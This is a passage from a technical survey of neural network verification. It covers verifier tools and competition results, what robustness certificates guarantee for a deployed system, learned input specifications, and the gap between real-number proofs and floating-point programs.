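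NNV3 applies this idea to new objects. If $c$ and the $v_i$ are whole videos, the star contains every video within the permitted changes. Another form includes the connections of a graph, for networks that predict flows in a power grid. A third treats the network's weights as uncertain, which can represent the rounding error from storing them at low precision. For a digit classifier with five hidden layers, NNV3 let the weights of one layer vary by up to 0.2% of their range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. It proved that the label stays the same for 69 of 100 images, against 13 for an earlier method. The computation is much slower when several layers or a very wide one can vary.

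NNV also checks individual and counterfactual fairness over continuous ranges of inputs and reports the share of cases it proved. For networks too large for these methods, it can sample inputs and give a statistical guarantee. Tumlin and colleagues present their experiments as demonstrations of feasibility, not tests of scale. NNV's breadth seems to come with weaker performance on specific problems. In the competition, it solved 28% of the power-grid problems and 11% of the Lyapunov problems.

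### The largest networks with proofs

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. These are robustness problems that allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them. For other properties, the largest network known to have a proof is an nn4sys network with 37 million parameters, because α,β-CROWN proved every problem in that benchmark. The tllverifybench and cgan networks are larger, but some of their problems ended in counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues do not list the proofs by network size.

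Parameter counts are a poor measure of difficulty. The 67 million parameters in tllverifybench are mostly zeros, and the network has two inputs. The vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters but were far harder to verify, with 3,072 inputs and attention layers that multiply, divide and exponentiate.

For specifications that are nonlinear in the outputs, the largest network in the competition is a power-grid network with 680,000 parameters. In 2019, Qin and colleagues proved label-distance specifications for a slightly larger classifier, with 860,000 parameters. Berrada and colleagues bounded the average softmax confidence of a larger network, with about 92,000 neurons, but their guarantee was weaker than what a random guess achieves. Among these examples, the size record for nonlinear specifications has hardly changed since 2019. However, one program can now handle a wider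 variety of formulas, and it succeeds more often without a new derivation.

### Language models

None of the benchmarks described by the competition involves verifying a language model. The closest is safeNLP, which uses two small sentence classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions that a chatbot should handle with care. An existing language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the classifier that follows, which has 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters.

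Each input set is the smallest box around the vectors that represent many paraphrases of a sentence. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier accepts the whole box in 418 of 1,080 cases and found a counterexample in the other 662. A proof covers those paraphrases but not new ones that fall outside the box. A counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no sentence.

Results on the vision transformers show how far verification is from handling the language model itself. These transformers use the same attention mechanism but have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers, with a simpler operation to make them easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 problems, for image changes of 1/255. The developers of NeuralSAT have started on larger models. The subtitle of their 2026 paper *ZonoGPT*, which Ladner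 and colleagues cite, describes a step "towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models".

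## What does a certificate say about a system in use?

Verifiers can now check many kinds of formulas, but each proof still covers only the inputs in its input set. Qin and colleagues changed the output property to be verified but kept small boxes around test examples as their input sets, because they could not define the set of reasonable inputs.

### What "64% verified" promises

For about 64% of the test states, the better-verified of the two pendulum models provably adds no energy from any state in the surrounding box of radius 0.06.

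The proofs guarantee the property for any new state inside one of the proved boxes, but give no information about states outside them, however close. The 64% also serves as a statistical estimate for new states. If they come from the same source as the test states, the verifier should find a proof for the box around about 64% of them. Every state lies in its own box, so the model should obey the law on at least that share. The sampling error would be about 0.6 percentage points if the test used all 27,000 states that Qin and colleagues had set aside. The estimate does not apply if the states in use come from elsewhere, for example from a pendulum that swings faster than any in the data.

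Someone who knows the new state exactly doesn't need a proof, because they can run the network and compare the two energies. A proof helps when the state is uncertain, perhaps because a sensor can be wrong by up to 0.06. For a classifier, the direct check is impossible because the specification refers to the true label, which nobody has for a new image. A verifier can then prove only that the network gives the same answer throughout the box, and that answer may be wrong.

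For the pendulum, a verifier could cover every state in the training range. The angle covers a full circle and the scaled angular velocity runs from $-1$ to 1. Boxes of radius 0.06 cover these states if their centres are at most 0.12 apart in both directions, which takes $53 \times 17 = 901$ boxes. The results would show which states have a proof.

Images have too many dimensions for such a map. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the distances between MNIST images of the same digit. Even the two most similar images of each digit differ in at least one pixel by well over 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. A box of that size around one image therefore contains no other image of the same digit. Geng and colleagues report that boxes around the training images cover 0% of the test images, and call such specifications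 overfitted.

### Does a higher verification bound identify the better model?

Qin and colleagues also claim that verification helps people choose between models. They argue that a user who has two models for a task, doesn't know how they were trained and cannot tell them apart by test error should prefer the one with the higher verification bound. They write that their experiments demonstrate this for each of their specifications, but they report comparisons only for the pendulum's energy and the label distance, not for the sums of digits.

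Each comparison involves one pair of models. If the verification bound were unrelated to performance on the task, the better-verified model would still perform better in both comparisons a quarter of the time. The test error also distinguished the two pendulum models, favouring the one with the lower verification bound.

The way the models were trained is a bigger problem. The better-verified pendulum model was trained with penalties on energy errors, and the better-verified image classifier was trained with a heavier penalty on robustness violations. Such training can improve both the verification bound and the behaviour on the task, so the two could rise together even if the bound added no information of its own. A user who doesn't know the training history might still learn something from the bound, but could instead count energy violations on the test states, or simulate 200 steps with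 each model, as Qin and colleagues did to judge the result. Both checks take far less computation than verification, and the simulation measures the behaviour the user cares about.

A verification bound also depends on how well the verifier handles a particular network. One model certainly satisfies a specification on more test examples than another if its verification bound is above the other's adversarial bound. This probably holds for the pendulum at a radius of 0.06, where the grid search seems to put the second model's share at about 57% at most, below the first model's verification bound of 64%. Without this comparison, ranking models by their verification bounds can mislead. On SVHN, the network trained only on attacked images had no proofs, yet it made fewer errors than the predictor-verifier network, both on unaltered images and under attack.

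To test the claim, researchers would need several dozen networks with different architectures, random seeds and penalty weights. They would fix the radius in advance and record each network's verification bound, adversarial bound, test error and rate of violations on unaltered inputs. They would then measure performance on the task, such as the average error over hundreds of simulated swings from random starting points. The results would support the claim if, among networks with the same training method and similar test errors, the verification bound predicted this performance better than the other three measures did. With 20 networks, the rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance. A study of this size is feasible for small networks, since the 2026 comparison of verified training methods used 300 training runs per method. That comparison covered accuracy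 and proofs, but not whether proofs predict performance on a further task.

### Learning the input set from pairs of images

Fog, blur and changes in lighting alter most pixels of a photograph by a large amount, so a small box around the photograph excludes the altered images. A box large enough to include them would also contain images that look nothing like the original. In 2019 Kohli and colleagues named learning specifications from human feedback as future work. Other researchers have tried to learn the input set from data.

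Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start with pairs of images, each made up of an original $x$ and an altered version $\tilde{x}$. They train a generator $g$ that takes the original and a short list of numbers $z$, called the code, and produces an altered image. The learned set contains everything the generator can produce from codes of limited length:

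$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

Suppose a one-number code brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount, up to 0.3. The learned set is then a line segment of images. A box of radius 0.3 would contain those images and every other image whose pixels each change by at most 0.3.

The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which has two other networks. The encoder looks at both images of a pair and proposes a distribution of codes $q(z \mid \tilde{x}, x)$ that could explain the change. The prior network sees only the original and predicts a distribution of codes $p(z \mid x)$. Training maximises

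$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log p(\tilde{x} \mid z, x)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(z \mid \tilde{x}, x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\right).$$

The first term rewards codes from which the generator can rebuild the altered image. The second penalises codes that are unlikely under the prior, which keeps the codes of real changes inside a ball of moderate size. Wong and Kolter prove that if training does well on both terms, the ball contains a code that reproduces the altered image with a small error. They add that real autoencoders may not reach the limit in which this error vanishes.

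Because the set is now a ball of codes, methods for ordinary robustness apply to it. A verifier can treat the generator and the classifier as one long network whose input is $z$. Wong and Kolter instead used randomized smoothing for their certificates, adding the noise to the code. They also trained classifiers against attacks that search the ball for harmful codes. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital corruption at the highest severity. The table gives accuracy in percent.

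| Training images | Clean images | Corrupted images | Corruptions absent from training | Attack at radius 3.9 | Attack at radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Real corruptions | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Attacks within the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

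The paper's text compares 66% for attack training with 17.8% for training on real corruptions, but the 17.8% is for the larger radius. At the same radius, the figures are 66.1% and 37.2%. The attack results also favour the networks in the last two rows, which were trained on the same set that the attacks searched. The results on real corruptions are fairer evidence, and they show that the learned set improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points.

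The task in a second experiment was to label the material of every pixel in photographs of 1,000 scenes, each shown under 25 lighting conditions. Compared with training on the real photographs, training against attacks within the learned set raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary changes of lighting from 45.2% to 41.7%.

None of the figures in the table is a proof, and a proof over the learned set would cover only what the generator can produce. Wong and Kolter acknowledge that such a set "lacks the mathematical rigor" of earlier ones. The two radii in the table are the 50th and 75th percentiles of the code lengths, so by this measure a proof at radius 3.9 would leave out about half of the real corruptions and one at 10.2 would leave out a quarter. The generator also reproduces the corruptions only approximately, with an average error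 of 0.005 on CIFAR-10. If this is a mean squared error on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the typical pixel is off by 0.07, or 18 of the 255 brightness steps. A verifier could allow for this by adding a box around every generated image, but the box would need a radius of at least 18/255, and even at 8/255 the best methods prove robustness for only about 40% of CIFAR-10 images.

A proof for the learned set around a received image also may not cover the unknown original. An ordinary box is symmetric, so if the received image lies within 8/255 of the original, the original lies within 8/255 of the received image, and a proof for the box around either image covers the other. A learned set may lack this symmetry. If the generator has learned only to add fog, the set around a foggy photograph contains foggier versions but not the clear original.

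### Using the network's neurons to define the input set

Geng and colleagues define the input set by the network's neuron activations. In a ReLU network, each neuron is either active or inactive for a given image, and images of the same class tend to share many of these states. For each class, the method counts how often each neuron is active over that class's training images. With a threshold of $\delta = 0.99$, a neuron active for at least 99% of the images must be active, one active for at most 1% must be inactive, and the others may be in either state. These conditions form an activation pattern, and the input set consists of every input that satisfies it.

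The set of inputs that share an activation pattern can be much larger than a box. In Bollig's network that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the first neuron is active exactly when $x_1 > x_2$, so the pattern "first neuron active" covers half of the plane. A box around the point $(1, 0.9)$ stays in that half only if its radius is below 0.05. Fixing the pattern also makes verification easier, because a ReLU whose state is known is linear. Geng and colleagues could use Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, almost without modification.

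A proof shows that the network labels an input as a 1 whenever the input follows the pattern for that digit, however far it is from any training image. The table shows how the threshold affects the pattern, with counts over the 1,135 test images of a 1 and the 8,865 test images of other digits.

| Threshold $\delta$ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Other images that follow it |
|---|---|---|
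| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

The proof holds at a threshold of 0.99, where the pattern for the digit 1 covers 84% of the test images of that digit. The abstract describes this as 84% of the data on MNIST, but the patterns for all ten digits at this threshold cover 78% of the test images. At 1.00, the pattern is too general for the proof to hold. Coverage falls quickly at lower thresholds because an image must meet every condition at once. If just 17 neurons each deviated independently for 1% of the images, coverage would fall to 84%.

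Geng and colleagues also proved that, at 0.99, no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. At 1.00, they could construct an input that follows both patterns for any pair of digits.

They then combined patterns with boxes by restricting each box to inputs that follow the pattern for the correct label. They tested this on seven MNIST problems from the 2021 competition whose boxes contain a known adversarial example, and proved all seven at a radius of 0.05 and six at 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they proved three of seven such problems at a radius of 0.12, and only against one wrong label each. These radii are much larger than usual, but the network still mislabels the adversarial images. The proofs succeed because those images do not follow the pattern and are therefore excluded from the input set.

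The proof for the digit 1 adds little for a single new image. To check whether the image follows the pattern, the user has to run the network, which already gives the label. The useful evidence comes from testing. None of the 8,865 test images of other digits followed the pattern, so an image that does is very likely to be a 1 if it resembles the images in the test set. An attacker who knows the pattern could try to alter an image of a 7 until it follows the pattern for 1, and the proof would then guarantee that the network calls it a 1.

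*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) continues this work by looking for minimal patterns. It argues that research has concentrated on verifying larger networks and largely overlooked what to verify. A pattern with fewer conditions covers more inputs, but it is harder to prove anything about, and more images of the wrong class can follow it.

Three benchmarks in the 2026 competition, those on sentence classifiers, generated pictures of cars, and a drone, also rely on learned parts, so the quality of those parts limits what the proofs show about a system in use.

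### Specifying the whole system

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) describe the difficulty more generally in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. Formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove, and all three are hard to write down for a system that learns. They say that specifying a learned component is "hard, perhaps even impossible" if its task amounts to a version of the Turing test. Bollig's point about pictures of dogs applies equally to a car's pedestrian-recognition component.

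They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, we can easily state that a car must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves, without mentioning the component that recognises objects. That component may then need only an approximate specification, which software could infer from examples of the system's behaviour. The sum of two digits in Qin and colleagues' experiments is a small example.

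However, specifying the whole system makes the model of the environment more important. A proof that a car keeps its distance has to cover what other drivers, pedestrians and the weather might do. Seshia and colleagues note that it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables for rush-hour traffic. A model that allows every conceivable behaviour would be safe, but it would produce too many false alarms for verification to be useful. The neural controllers with stability proofs avoid this problem because a few equations of motion describe their environment.

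Seshia and colleagues propose finding assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the proof and that the system can check while it runs. Ideally these are the weakest sufficient assumptions, but a stronger one may be easier to check. They report that extracting such assumptions has worked in simple cases. The map of 901 boxes for the pendulum would work in the same way. The system would look up its current state and switch to a simpler controller if no proof covered that state. The lookup takes almost no time, but it is only as reliable as the sensors that measure the state.

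Some systems keep learning after release. A proof about the current weights does not cover the updated ones, so the verifier must either allow for future changes or run again after each update.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Even with a perfect specification, most proofs concern a network that computes with real numbers, while the network in use is a program that rounds after every operation. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate the difference with the SoftSign activation function, $x / (1 + |x|)$. With real numbers, SoftSign always rises with $x$. In the usual 32-bit format, it sometimes falls:

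| Input $x$ | $1 + x$ after rounding | SoftSign after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.93750000 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |

The 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, and 16.00000286 lies exactly halfway between two of them. The computer rounds it up, so the denominator grows by more than the numerator, and the output falls slightly. A proof that a network with this function is monotonic could therefore hold for real numbers but not for the program.

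The order of operations also affects the result, because $(a + b) + c$ and $a + (b + c)$ can round differently. ONNX, the standard file format for exchanging networks, doesn't fix this order, so one file can give slightly different outputs on different machines. Manino and colleagues therefore test tools that verify the program itself, written in C. They built 912 test problems, ranging from single functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the correct answers to most of them, either from how they constructed the problem or from trying every possible 32-bit input. They gave each of eight software verifiers 15 minutes of computing time per problem.

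| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly declared safe | Wrongly declared unsafe | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the problems and a wrong one for 3%. Most of the wrong answers were reports of bugs that did not exist, which waste an engineer's time. PeSCo's ten wrong answers were false proofs of safety, which are more dangerous. The verifiers did best on single layers, where the average verifier solved 42% of the problems. Of the 296 problems about networks that control a cart, an aircraft or a spacecraft, CBMC solved 80 and the other verifiers solved none. No verifier solved any of the 35 problems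 about networks that estimate how aircraft and other systems move, although these networks have only 32 to 64 neurons per layer.

In 180 of the problems, the program calls mathematical functions, such as the exponential, whose code the verifiers do not get. Adding this code removed nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on these problems, but most of the new answers that CPAChecker and PeSCo gave were wrong. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, has also progressed unevenly. It solved 162 problems in its 2024 version, 231 in 2025 with ten wrong answers, and 114 in 2026 with none wrong.

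The study also gives a rough idea of how often rounding changes a verdict. Manino and colleagues translated problems from the 2022 neural network competition into C and reran the known counterexamples. For 206 of the 208 unsafe problems, at least one counterexample also broke the property in the C program, and they dropped the other two. This suggests that real-number and floating-point arithmetic usually agree, but it tests only counterexamples. They had no such check for the 125 problems that the competition's verifiers had declared safe, and relied on the proofs for real numbers. They also cite earlier work in which rounding errors were large enough to invalidate many proofs.

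A safety margin can close the gap without a software verifier. If rounding changes the violation $F$ by at most $\eta$ on the given machine, a proof that $F \le -\eta$ for real numbers guarantees $F \le 0$ for the program. The value of $\eta$ has to come from an analysis of that program. The margin matters little for a classifier that scores the true label far above the others. Monotonicity rules out a margin because it also covers pairs of identical inputs, whose scores differ by zero, so a lender would have to accept a program whose score may fall by up to $\eta$ when an applicant's income rises.
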